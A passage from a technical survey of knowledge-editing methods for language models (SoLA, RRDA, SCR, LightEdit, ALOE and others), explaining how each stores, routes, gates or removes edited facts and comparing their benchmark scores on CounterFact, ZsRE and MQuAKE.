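To remove an edit, a user deletes its key from the index. The adapter then no longer acts on the question, and the base model answers as it did before. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with five ZsRE questions. The base model put the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, the edit changed the answer to Cancer, and deleting the key restored the answer Hydra. Deleting three other keys restored the old answers to their questions, and the fifth edit, whose key remained, still worked.

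SoLA's design provides most of the evidence here, since five questions would be weak evidence for a statistical claim. No edit changes the base model's weights, so the output is exactly the original one when no adapter is active. SoLA also trains each adapter without the others, so a deleted edit has no effect on later ones.

GRACE doesn't fully have this property. In the toy layer, the chancellor edit shrank the radius of the prime minister's entry, so one rewording no longer matched. Deleting the chancellor's entry doesn't restore the old radius, so the rewording still gets the outdated answer. SoLA uses one fixed threshold for all keys, so adding or deleting a key doesn't change which inputs another edit applies to, unless both keys are close enough to match the same input.

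If a user has entered several wordings of a question as separate edits, each has its own key, and the user must delete all the keys. If a question has been edited twice, deleting only the newer key brings back the earlier edit rather than the base model's answer. SoLA's rule doesn't specify which of two identical keys takes precedence while both are present.

Deleting the key leaves the adapter on disk, so the user can reinstate the edit by restoring the key, without any training. But this isn't secure deletion, because anyone with access to the files could switch the adapter on again. If the edit contained private information, the user would have to delete the adapter as well. That is simple when the adapter serves one edit, but if it serves a task with several questions, deleting it removes the other edits too.

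### Earlier ways to undo edits

Reversible model editors existed before SoLA, although Luo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is the first. SERAC already stored its edits as a list of text in 2022, and Mitchell and colleagues specified that the base model answers everything when the list is empty, so deleting one line removes one edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues listed as an advantage of GRACE that "edits can easily be undone without impacting the model". *Larimar* (2024), which stores facts in an external memory, included a "fast and selective fact forgetting operation" two years before SoLA. SoLA may still be the first editor with separate low-rank adapters whose designers demonstrated the removal of individual edits.

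Researchers have also studied how to reverse edits that have no entry to delete. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) trained special tokens to cancel edits supplied in the prompt. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes MEMENTO, which learns a prompt intended to recover an edited model's original answers without changing the model's weights.

Removing one edit is much harder when many edits share the same weights. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this without access to the original model or a full record of the edits. They split the edited weight matrix into rank-one components and modified only the largest ones, where earlier work had found most of the edited information. They then trained a gate for each entry in these components' vectors to shrink the entries involved in the unwanted facts.

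In one test, Jiang and colleagues used GPT2-XL with facts that the editor ROME had written directly into its weights. For the edits that should remain, the model's outputs after the selective reversal matched the edited model's 74% of the time. Completely removing the largest components reduced this to 21%. The researchers conclude that a moderate number of edits can be separated in this way.

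## RRDA: retrieved text with one adapter for edited questions and another for the rest

MELO, ELDER and SoLA store edited facts in low-rank adapters. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (Huang, June 2026) describes RRDA, which stores the facts as text and uses the same two adapters for every edit. When a question concerns an edit, RRDA adds the stored statement to the prompt, and an edit adapter makes the new answer more likely than the old one. For all other questions, a locality adapter makes the old answer more likely.

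### Three routes through the model

For the CounterFact edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, RRDA stores the edit prompt followed by the new answer. A router compares each incoming prompt with the stored statements and picks one of them or none. RRDA then follows a fixed policy:

- For the original edit prompt, it adds the statement and uses the edit adapter with a gate of 0.75.
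- For any other prompt that the router matches to a statement, it adds the statement and uses the edit adapter with a gate of 0.50.
- For every remaining prompt, it adds no text and uses the locality adapter with a gate of 0.75.

The gate scales the adapter's output. Huang chose the three values on validation data and kept them for all tests.

The policy treats the original edit prompt as a separate category, which is easy in a test because every prompt has a label. In use, RRDA would have to identify these prompts itself, which it could do, for example, by comparing each input with a list of the exact edit prompts. But people rarely type the exact words of an edit, so nearly all real questions would take one of the other two routes. The separate category also guarantees that an edit prompt gets its statement, regardless of the router's output. This probably raised the published scores very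 little, because the routers that Huang selected recognized every edit prompt in their own tests.

The third route departs further from earlier systems because it sends inputs that match no edit through the locality adapter, whereas MELO and SoLA give them exactly the base model's output. In RRDA, even a request for a poem is therefore handled by a changed model. Huang's tests contain only factual prompts with an old and a new answer, so they don't show how the adapter affects such requests.

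### Training the two adapters

Let *s(x, y)* be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the answer *y* after the prompt *x*. Both adapters train on a ranking loss:

*softplus(m − s(x, y⁺) + s(x, y⁻))*

Here *y⁺* is the answer the model should prefer, *y⁻* is the other answer, and *m* is a margin. *softplus(z)* = log(1 + *eᶻ*) is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large.

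Suppose that *m* is 1 and that, for the Darrieux question, the score is −2 for "English" and −1 for "French". The loss is softplus(2) ≈ 2.13. If training raises the score for "English" to −1 and lowers the score for "French" to −3, the loss falls to softplus(−1) ≈ 0.31.

Huang trains the edit adapter on both the ranking loss and the ordinary loss on the new answer. The locality adapter trains on the ranking loss alone, with the roles of the answers reversed and no statement in the prompt. For a neighbouring question, such as the one about Michel Rocard's mother tongue, it learns to keep "French" ranked above "English".

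Both adapters have rank 8 and train for 500 steps. The store of edits is complete before testing begins, and Huang warns that longer sequences of edits may reveal other failures. Removing an edit also restores the original answer less reliably than in SoLA. After a user deletes the stored statement, the question goes through the locality adapter instead of the unchanged base model, so the original answer may not return.

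### Results on three sets of 1,000 edits

Huang used 1,000 edits from each of CounterFact, ZsRE and MQuAKE-CF. Questions in MQuAKE-CF require combining several facts, some of them edited. A prompt counts as correct if the intended answer has a higher score *s* than the alternative. This differs from checking what the model writes (see "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree").

Each table cell gives RRDA's accuracy, followed by that of a comparison system with the same stored text and router but a single adapter trained only on the new answers. A second comparison system, whose training also penalized changes on out-of-scope prompts, scored almost the same.

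| Base model and edits | All prompts | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ZsRE | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MQuAKE-CF | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZsRE | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.70 |
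| Qwen3-8B, MQuAKE-CF | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

On CounterFact and ZsRE, RRDA's advantage is mostly in locality, and the two systems handle rewordings about equally well. On CounterFact, each system fails on more than a third of the rewordings.

On MQuAKE-CF, the router sends nearly every prompt along the edit route, so the locality adapter hardly ever acts, and the edit adapter alone reaches the same 0.99 with Llama. The improvement over the single-adapter system on this dataset must therefore come from the ranking loss or the gates. These scores aren't comparable with other results on MQuAKE-CF, because the stored text for each case already contains all of its edited facts and Huang built the locality prompts from other cases.

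### The best router depends on the out-of-scope questions

Huang compared several routers. The simplest matches a prompt to an edit if it contains the edited subject's name, and a stricter version also requires some of the words for the relation, such as "mother tongue". The third is a small neural network trained on pairs of prompts and statements, and its only input is which words occur in them. The fourth uses BGE, a model that turns texts into vectors, and measures how similar the vectors are. The table shows the share of prompts that each router handled correctly, with a dash where Huang lists no score.

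| Router | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's name | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Subject's name and relation words | – | 0.87 | – |
| Trained network | 0.87 | – | 0.78 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Embedding similarity is best on two datasets and worst on CounterFact, where it correctly left only 49% of the out-of-scope prompts unrouted. CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts repeat an edit prompt's question with a different subject. For example, "The mother tongue of Michel Rocard is" differs from the edit prompt only in the name, so their embeddings are close. About half of such prompts would therefore be given a false statement about someone else.

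Huang's ZsRE prompts present the opposite problem because they keep the edited subject but ask about something else. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) gives an example in which the edit moves the genus Epaspidoceras to the family Noctuidae, and the out-of-scope question asks for the taxon rank of Epaspidoceras. A router that looks only for the subject's name accepts every question of this kind, so it scored zero on out-of-scope prompts. Requiring relation words as well raised the score to 0.91. Embedding similarity scored 0.90 but missed fewer in-scope questions, so its overall accuracy was higher.

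Multi-step questions often share few words with the edits they depend on, so the router must match them by meaning. This explains the trained network's score of 0.78 on MQuAKE-CF.

Huang used validation data to choose a router for each dataset, picking the trained network for CounterFact and embedding similarity for the other two. A deployed system won't know in advance which kind of question it will get. Its users will ask about neighbouring subjects, other properties of the edited subject, and consequences that take several steps to work out. The evidence for handling the first two is best for the trained network. On an additional CounterFact test with misleading prompts, including some about a different relation of the edited subject, it was right about 99% of the time, compared with 79% for a router that used only the subject's name. But its training had included similar prompts, so,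 as with SERAC's classifier, the result may not carry over to new kinds of misleading prompts.

On CounterFact, the network recognized every edit prompt and was the best at rejecting out-of-scope prompts, but its overall accuracy was only 0.87, so most of its errors were probably missed rewordings. When it misses a rewording, RRDA adds no statement, and the locality adapter pushes the model toward the outdated answer. The locality adapter seems to do little extra harm, since adding it to the edit adapter lowered accuracy on rewordings only from 0.633 to 0.628.

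### If the text is in the prompt, why train an adapter?

In Huang's ablation on CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.41 with neither stored text nor adapters, 0.79 with text alone, and 0.82 with text and both adapters. Adding the text accounts for more than nine tenths of the total improvement. Because 40% of the test prompts are out of scope, a model that always chose the old answer would score 0.40, so the 0.41 reflects almost no knowledge of the edits.

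Retrieved text with a single adapter trained on the new answers also scored 0.79, so the training added almost nothing. Accuracy stayed between 0.801 and 0.803 when Huang varied the adapters' trainable parameters from 1.31 million to 20.97 million, so bigger adapters didn't help either.

He and colleagues had already argued in March 2025 against changing a model's parameters for small updates. New facts arrive as text, which people can read, check and correct. Writing them into weights loses these advantages and can disturb other knowledge that depends on the same weights. It also tends to miss the consequences of an update. An update may name the new US president without saying which school the president's grandchild attends, and nobody can collect every such related fact in advance. A model given the update in its prompt can combine it with what it already knows.

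Their alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), trains nothing. It selects text in two steps:

- A retriever finds the stored statements most similar to the question.
- The model itself then picks the statement that answers the question, or replies "no relevant fact".

If the model picks a statement, SCR adds it to the prompt; otherwise the model gets the question alone. He and colleagues included the second step because questions about an edited subject's other properties were very similar to the stored statements. A similarity cut-off would treat many of these questions as covered by the edit, as a router based on the subject's name does.

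He and colleagues compared SCR with eight editors on Llama-3.1-8B, using generated answers and 839 false facts about well-known subjects. The last column covers questions whose answers depend on an edited fact, such as a question about the currency of a person's new country of citizenship. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights directly.

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Using the fact (%) |
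|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |

SCR depends on how well the base model uses its prompt. With the older Llama-2-7B, SCR's reliability on the same edits was only 52.3%. Even with Llama-3.1, SCR failed on almost two thirds of the questions that use an edited fact, though it did much better than the editors.

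Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), many of them from the same group, then tested whether editing the weights helps when retrieval is also available. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, they added SCR's retrieval to edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After all the ZsRE edits, the average of the four measures was 55.7 for SCR on the unedited model, 48.6 on a model edited with AlphaEdit, and 41.3 on one edited with WISE. With AlphaEdit, most of the loss was on questions that use an edited fact, where accuracy fell from 46.4% to 26.8%. The edits apparently damaged abilities the model needs to use the retrieved text.

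Editing weights is also harder in models that reason at length before answering. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the father of Eteocles to Dagobert. The edited model's reasoning began with "Dagobert", then expressed doubt and concluded that the father was Clovis I. On this model, SCR's reliability after sequential edits was 90%, compared with 46% for the best editor that changed weights. He, Song and colleagues (2025) had found the same advantage for SCR in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*.

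None of these comparisons includes a system that uses a scope test to switch low-rank adapters on and off. The only LoRA variant among the baselines, AdaLoRA, trained one set of adapters on every edit in turn and scored close to zero. The results are therefore strong evidence against writing a long series of facts into shared weights, but much weaker evidence about MELO, SoLA or RRDA. Ren and colleagues caution against reading their findings as a complete rejection of parameter editing. SCR also takes about twice as long per question as a model edited with AlphaEdit.

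### How much the locality adapter protects

Huang answers the objection by arguing that retrieved text helps to introduce an edit, but a system must also keep the edit from affecting other questions. On ZsRE, retrieved text alone could harm locality. Also on ZsRE, RRDA's locality was 12 percentage points higher than the single-adapter system's with Llama and 18 points higher with Qwen.

Retrieval looks weaker under a strict test of locality. Ren and colleagues checked whether answers to out-of-scope questions stayed identical to the base model's, whereas He and colleagues measured how much of the model's correct knowledge survived the edits. In Ren's test, 46% of answers stayed identical after sequential editing with SCR, a retrieval method, compared with 67% for WISE and 100% for GRACE.

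RRDA's gains don't show that it would do better on the strict test of locality, which is agreement with the base model. Three edit adapters, each trained with a different loss, all scored 0.7625 on out-of-scope ZsRE prompts with Llama. The simplest explanation is that the base model handled unrouted prompts in those runs without any adapter. RRDA scores higher than the unedited model on this measure, which would be impossible if the measure were agreement with the base model. The locality adapter therefore seems mainly to correct preferences that the base model already had, rather than undo damage from the edits. That may be useful, but a retrieval system that leaves unrouted prompts to the base model already passes the strict test on those prompts.

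The locality adapter also cannot correct routing mistakes, because it acts only on prompts that the router does not route. The ZsRE router correctly leaves 90% of out-of-scope prompts unrouted, and RRDA's locality is slightly lower, at 0.88.

### Suppressing the old answer without an adapter

Retrieval can also fail because a model may give the old answer even with the new fact in its prompt. *PromptCD* (2026) calls such facts "stubborn" and reports that editing through the prompt became less accurate as models grew larger or had more training. Newer models are better at following a prompt, but their old knowledge may also be harder to override. This is a good reason to lower the probability of the old answer as well as supply the new one. RRDA's edit adapter lowers that probability through its ranking loss. Other work from 2026 suppresses old answers without an adapter.

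LightEdit, the system that Jung and colleagues introduced, starts with a trained classifier that checks the five stored statements most similar to the question. If none is relevant, the base model answers alone. Otherwise, LightEdit puts the relevant statements in the prompt and adjusts the choice of the answer's first token. Applied to each candidate token *t*, the rule is

*score(t) = log p(t | new facts, question) − α log p(t | subject, relation)*

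where the second probability is the one the model gives without the new facts, and *α* is 0.2. Suppose that "French" has a probability of 0.5 and "English" 0.4 when the Darrieux edit is in the prompt, and that without it they have 0.9 and 0.001. The model would normally answer "French". The adjusted scores are −0.67 for "French" and 0.47 for "English", so the new answer wins.

On 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, this adjustment raised reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 and generalization by the same amount, while locality stayed above 0.99. Removing the classifier lowered locality to 0.46, so the scope test again affects locality far more than any later step. The classifier was right on every ZsRE test pair but only 83% of CounterFact pairs. LightEdit's locality on CounterFact was still 0.98, but its generalization was 0.81, so the classifier probably missed rewordings more often than it accepted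 neighbouring subjects. RRDA's trained network seems to have the same bias.

Too much suppression can also lower reliability. With *α* at 0.5, LightEdit's reliability on ZsRE fell to 0.87. One likely reason is that the rule favours any token whose probability was near zero beforehand, even if the new fact hardly supports it. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.001 would score 4.6, compared with 2.5 for "English".

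*PromptCD* describes a safeguard against this. The method runs the model with two prompts, one encouraging the desired behaviour and one discouraging it, and favours tokens that are more likely under the first, considering only those that are already plausible. Without this restriction, the share of Llama-2-7B's outputs that contained either the old or the new answer fell from 78% to 31%. Adding the method to MeLLo, which breaks multi-step questions into simpler ones and retrieves edits for each, raised accuracy on 3,000 MQuAKE questions from 32.6% to 43.1%. Running the model twice makes each token take 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, a delay that a trained adapter avoids.

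Another reason to change weights, given in *FisherEdit* (2026), is that the edit remains available when retrieval misses it, ranks it too low or is switched off. This applies to direct weight edits but not to adapters behind a router, because the adapter also stays off when the router misses a question. Text works better when a fact changes repeatedly. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) points out that successive weight edits about the world's richest person overwrite one another, so the model loses the record of who held the position when. A text store can keep a dated statement for each holder.

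## ALOE: a gate for each edit inside the model's own layer

RRDA's router chooses a route before the model processes the question. In September 2026, Zeyan Li, Hu Xu and Jianfeng Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University introduced ALOE, which makes this choice inside one layer of the model, using a small gate for each edit. They divide editing into an address problem, which is to determine which hidden states an edit should act on, and a write problem, which is to determine what the edit adds to the layer's output there. A method can fail at one and not the other. GRACE's failures to recognize reworded questions are address failures. WISE's garbled answers, such as "Dutchian" for "Persian", are probably write failures.

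### The untrained address in an ordinary update

An ordinary low-rank update adds *UVᵀh* to a layer's output, where *h* is the input vector. This is the adapter *BAx* in other letters. If *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the columns of *U* and *V*, the update is a sum:

*UVᵀh = (v₁·h)u₁ + … + (vₙ·h)uₙ*

Each dot product determines how much of the corresponding *uᵢ* enters the output, so *V* already works as a set of addresses. But *V* has not been trained to distinguish rewordings from neighbouring questions. It also has no threshold, so any input that isn't perpendicular to *vᵢ* adds some of *uᵢ* to the output.

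ROME's update for a single fact shows where such an address comes from. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

*ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

Here *k* is the hidden state for the edited fact, *r* is the required change in the output, and *C* summarizes the hidden states that occur in ordinary text. The write is *r*, and the address is *C⁻¹k* divided by a constant. Multiplying by *C⁻¹* turns the address away from directions that are common in ordinary text, but the formula doesn't use rewordings or neighbouring questions. In the toy layer, with *C* set to the identity matrix, the prime minister edit has the address (1, 0). The chancellor question at (0.8, 0.6) then gets 0.8 of the write, the same spillover as with the shared adapter in the first section.

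Questions about the edited subject are a particular weakness. ROME takes *k* from the last token of the subject's name. A left-to-right model computes that hidden state before it reads the words that follow, so *k* can't depend on the relation if the relation comes after the name. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ROME changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, and the edited model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became related to Britain.

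### One gate, with numbers

ALOE replaces the plain dot products with gates. The layer computes

*Wh + Ug(h)*

and the gate for edit *i* is

*gᵢ(h) = φ(αᵢ(vᵢ·h̄ − τᵢ))*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *W* is a frozen weight matrix, the second one in a feed-forward block.
- *h* is the input to *W* for one token, and *h̄* is the same vector scaled to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
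- *vᵢ* is the edit's address, *τᵢ* is its threshold, and *αᵢ* sets how sharply the gate opens around the threshold.
- *φ* is the logistic function with its lowest values, up to 0.001, cut to exactly 0.
- *uᵢ*, a column of *U*, is the edit's write.

Suppose that training has turned the prime minister edit's address in the toy layer from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6), away from the chancellor question. Let *τ* be 0.65 and *α* be 20. The gate then has these values:

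- For the prime minister question, *v·h̄* = 0.8, and the gate is *φ*(20 × 0.15) = *φ*(3) ≈ 0.95.
- For the chancellor question, *v·h̄* = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the gate is *φ*(20 × (−0.37)) = *φ*(−7.4) = 0.

With a write of 1.05, the output is +1 for the prime minister question and exactly the base model's for the chancellor question. The rewording at (0.9, 0.2) scores about 0.65 after scaling, which is at the threshold, so its gate is 0.50. Its output of 0.53 still has the right sign, so a half-open gate can be enough for a correct answer.

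*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had already used a gated vector for each correction. It added one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or for each wrong token in a generated answer. Each neuron had a trained key, a bias and an output vector, which correspond to ALOE's address, threshold and write. ALOE differs mainly in how it trains the addresses and in fitting all the writes together.

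Each edit in ALOE takes as much space as a rank-1 adapter, plus two numbers. For the matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 14,336 + 4,096 + 2 = 18,434 numbers. The model evaluates every gate for every token, so the extra computation grows with the number of edits. At about 3,200 edits, *U* and *V* together would be as large as *W*.

### Learning from rewordings and same-subject questions

ALOE first learns a score for how well a question matches an edit. For each edit, it uses a rewording that should match, an out-of-scope input that should not, and several questions about the same subject but a different relation. For the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, such a question might ask where she was born. These questions are hard negatives, meaning non-matches that are easy to mistake for matches, because they contain the name the edit is about.

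Two trained matrices, *Q* for questions and *K* for edits, produce the score. If *t* is the text of the edit request and *k* is the vector *Kh(t)* scaled to length 1, a question *x* scores

*s(x, t) = c Qh(x)·k*

where *c* is a positive constant. Training pushes the rewording's score above those of the same-subject questions, and above that of the out-of-scope input by a fixed margin. It also pushes different edits apart and balances the relations in each batch, so that common ones don't dominate.

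The score is a dot product, so *Q* can move from *h(x)* to *k* as its transpose: *c Qh(x)·k = h(x)·(cQᵀk)*. The single vector *cQᵀk* gives the same scores as the two matrices, and ALOE uses it as the edit's starting address.

The key has to come from the whole request, including the subject's name. With keys that ignored the subject, 632 edits shared only 179 different addresses. With keys from the full request, each edit had its own address, and simulated writes went to the right edit 99.8% of the time, up from 69.8%.

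Treating every other relation of the subject as a negative has a drawback, because some of those answers should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test set that lists, for each relation, the others that depend on it. Changing a person's mother, for example, may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. RippleEdits uses only questions about relations outside this list to test whether an edit has spread too far. ALOE's published procedure has no such list, so it could train a gate to stay closed for a question whose answer follows from the edit, which would be a mistake under Mitchell and colleagues' definition of scope.

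### Refining the addresses and calibrating the gates

The starting addresses come from hidden states of prewritten prompts. Once the model generates its own tokens, its hidden states drift away from these. ALOE therefore has the model continue each request and records the hidden states along the way. It then adjusts every address for up to 3,000 steps to reduce

*max(0, m − lowest positive score + highest negative score)²*

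where *m* is a margin. A positive score is *v·h* for a state that should open the gate, and a negative score is *v·h* for one that should not. Only the worst case on each side counts, so an address can't make up for one bad case by doing well on the others.

Calibration then sets *τ* and *α* so that the highest-scoring negative gets a gate of 0 and the lowest-scoring positive gets 0.9. In the toy layer, suppose the lowest positive is the rewording, with a score of 0.65, and the highest negative is the chancellor question, with 0.28. Setting *τ* to 0.56 and *α* to 25 comes very close to the target, raising the rewording's gate from 0.50 to 0.91 while the chancellor's stays at 0. Calibration doesn't guarantee a high gate for a rewording that wasn't among the calibration states. If some negative scores higher than some positive, no threshold can separate them, and ALOE chooses values that balance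 the worst errors on both sides.

### Fitting all the writes together

To find out what each edit should add, ALOE first trains a separate change to *W* for each edit, for 25 steps, and compresses it to rank 16. The effect of this change on the layer's output becomes column *i* of a target matrix *Y*. ALOE then solves for all the writes at once:

*U₀ = YG⁺ᵀ(G⁺G⁺ᵀ + λG⁻G⁻ᵀ + μI)⁻¹*

*G⁺* contains the gate values for states that should open a gate, and *G⁻* those for states that should not. The *λ* term keeps writes small where gates open by mistake, and the *μ* term keeps writes small in general.

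ALOE solves for the writes together because gates can overlap. Suppose the prime minister and chancellor questions each open their own gate to 0.9 and the other's to 0.3. Writes of +1 and −1 would produce only +0.6 and −0.6, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Without the *λ* and *μ* terms, the joint solution is +1.67 and −1.67, which produces exactly +1 and −1. But each write depends on the other. If a user deleted the chancellor edit, the prime minister question would produce 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5 instead of 1. SoLA's separately trained adapters don't have this problem.

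ALOE finally freezes the gates and trains *U* on the requested answers for up to 100 more steps.

### High locality and few rewordings

ALOE was tested on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,301 from ZsRE and 1,266 from KnowEdit, which covers several kinds of knowledge. A generated answer counted only if it matched the requested one exactly. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, reliability ranged from 0.955 to 0.999 and locality from 0.981 to 1.000, but generalization was only 0.217 to 0.472.

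None of the five other editors in the comparison was as consistent as ALOE. On both Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their reliability on CounterFact. GRACE responded to almost no rewordings (see "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree"). But on Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit matched ALOE's perfect locality on KnowEdit and ZsRE and generalized better, scoring 0.80 and 0.89 compared with ALOE's 0.47 and 0.46.

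The comparison may also favour ALOE because ALOE receives all the edits at once. Its designers describe the edits as a "stream", which suggests that the other editors received them in sequence. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that MEMIT failed after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, but that editing in a single batch still worked with 10,000. Some of ALOE's lead over MEMIT may therefore come from fitting the edits together rather than from better addresses.

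Low gate values on reworded requests explain most of the failure to generalize. In 256 CounterFact cases on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edit's own gate averaged 0.860 on original requests and 0.057 on rewordings. For most rewordings, the write never reaches the output, however accurate it is. Calibration aims for a gate value of at least 0.9 on every positive state, so the tested rewordings can't have been well represented among those states.

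The gates explain the correct answers less well. If every gate were either closed or as open as on a typical original request, a mean of 0.057 would imply that only about 7% of rewordings opened one. Yet generalization was at least 21.7% in every test. Some partly open gates were probably enough, as in the toy layer, and other gates may have opened at a later token than the one measured.

Out-of-scope inputs usually passed through unchanged. The median change in their hidden states was zero and the mean was 11.5%, so a minority must have changed by much more.

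### Learned addresses against raw hidden states

A separate experiment tested only the first stage of construction, using 632 CounterFact examples with 34 relations. The subjects and exact wordings of these examples had not appeared in training. Each question also had 16 competing keys for other relations of the same subject. The table compares the learned score with similarity between raw hidden states of the same dimension. The first row gives the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, so 0.5 is chance.

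| Measure | Learned score | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pair scores higher (AUC) | 0.998 | 0.637 |
| Matching questions above a preset threshold | 99.1% | 18.0% |
| Right relation ranked first for the subject | 85.8% | 31.2% |

At the same threshold, the learned score wrongly accepted 4.2% of the negatives. The method worked about equally well on three other models without retuning.

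*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* found a similar advantage in 2024, using neighbouring subjects as negatives. In the raw hidden states, unrelated prompts with similar wording were closer to an edit than its rewordings were in 46% of cases on T5-small, 10% on GPT2-XL and 11% on Llama-2-7B. A small trained network, PENME, reduced these figures to 6.4%, 2.8% and 0%.

PENME also generalized much better than ALOE, scoring 0.906 after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, with a locality of 0.869. Its task is easier because it returns a stored answer and so can't make write errors. Still, its scores suggest that ALOE's gates reject more rewordings than necessary, for a small gain in locality.

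ALOE's learned score recognized 99.1% of its test questions, but the finished gates rarely open for rewordings. These results are hard to reconcile if the test questions were rewordings, as in training. ALOE's designers attribute the missed rewordings to the address, which seems right for the finished system, but the problem may not arise in the first stage of construction. Refinement might pull each address too close to the original request, or the test questions might have been easier than the later rewordings. Measuring the gates on the same rewordings after each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

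The ablations partly narrow this down. ALOE's designers removed one stage at a time, using 256 CounterFact edits:

- Removing refinement lowered reliability by 55.0 percentage points.
- Removing calibration lowered reliability by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5 points, while generalization rose slightly.
- Removing the *λ* term changed no score by more than half a point.

Strict thresholds therefore appear to reduce generalization only slightly. The *λ* term probably matters so little because calibration has already closed most gates on the states the term is meant to protect.

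### Same-subject questions are missing from the locality scores

ALOE's high locality is weak evidence that its hard negatives worked, because the standard out-of-scope prompts in CounterFact and ZsRE rarely concern the edited subject. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes a gate that checks only for the subject's name, like the simplest of Huang's routers. In a sample of 100 CounterFact edits, this gate opened for every rewording and for only 0.2% of the out-of-scope prompts, so a gate can do very well on CounterFact without distinguishing one relation from another.

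The best evidence on same-subject questions is therefore the ranking experiment, in which the right relation came first 85.8% of the time. This is much better than with raw hidden states, but it is still wrong in about one case in seven. Such errors matter most when a model has several edits about one person. Standard tests seldom cover this situation because, as *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) points out, they usually edit only one relation per subject.

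These questions are also difficult for other systems. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* identifies them as the main open problem for its editor, INLAY. An additional check on the relation only reduced the rate at which INLAY applied edits where it shouldn't from 97% to 67%. ALOE's training may well do better, but confirming that would require testing the finished model's answers to such questions.

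### What adding an edit later would require

ALOE's experiments fit all of a model's edits at once, so they don't show how it would handle an edit that arrives later. The formula *cQᵀk* gives a starting address for any request, so a new address would be fairly easy to compute if someone had kept *Q* and *K*, which ALOE discards after construction.

PENME's results give some idea of how well such reuse works. Its network was trained on 2,000 CounterFact examples other than the edits and then frozen, and edits were added one at a time. On Llama-2-7B, generalization on CounterFact was 0.818, compared with 0.906 when the network had trained on the edits themselves, and locality was unchanged. On ZsRE, whose questions look different from the training examples, generalization fell from 0.966 to 0.792 and locality from 0.987 to 0.716.

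The existing gates are a bigger difficulty, since ALOE calibrated them without the new question. If a later edit concerns the same subject, its question might open an old gate. Recalibrating that gate requires the states for which it should still open, but ALOE also discards the prompts that produced them. Adding edits would therefore require keeping these prompts or their hidden states. Transformer-Patcher keeps a random sample of earlier queries and trains each new neuron to stay inactive on them. This protects earlier inputs from the new neuron, but it doesn't stop an old neuron from responding to a new question.

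How much the writes would have to change depends on how much the gates overlap. If the new gate stays closed on the earlier states, and the old gates stay closed on the new edit's states, the joint equation separates, and ALOE could compute the new write alone and leave the others unchanged. If the gates overlap, every write may need to change a little.

Efficient ways to make such changes already exist for direct weight edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives an update that adds one edit at a time and, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights as fitting all edits together. It uses only the current weights, the original weights and a stored matrix that summarizes the earlier keys. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method and test it on up to 10,000 edits. The computation per edit doesn't grow with the number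 of earlier edits.

Both methods assume that the earlier keys stay fixed. In ALOE's equation, the gate values serve as the keys. Each new edit adds a gate, which adds an entry to every earlier key, and recalibration changes the existing entries, so the stored matrix would be out of date. An exact update also would not reproduce the final training steps on *U*, because they are not part of the least-squares solution. A practical compromise might be to freeze the old gates, fit each new edit around them, and rebuild everything from stored prompts once too many gates overlap.

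## HoReN and LadderEdit: finding and storing 50,000 edits

ALOE was tested on at most 1,301 edits. Two other systems from 2026 reached 50,000. HoReN, which Fang and colleagues released in May, focuses on finding the right edit among many. LadderEdit, which Yu and colleagues released in October, focuses on reducing the space each edit takes up. Yu's group is different from the one behind MELO.

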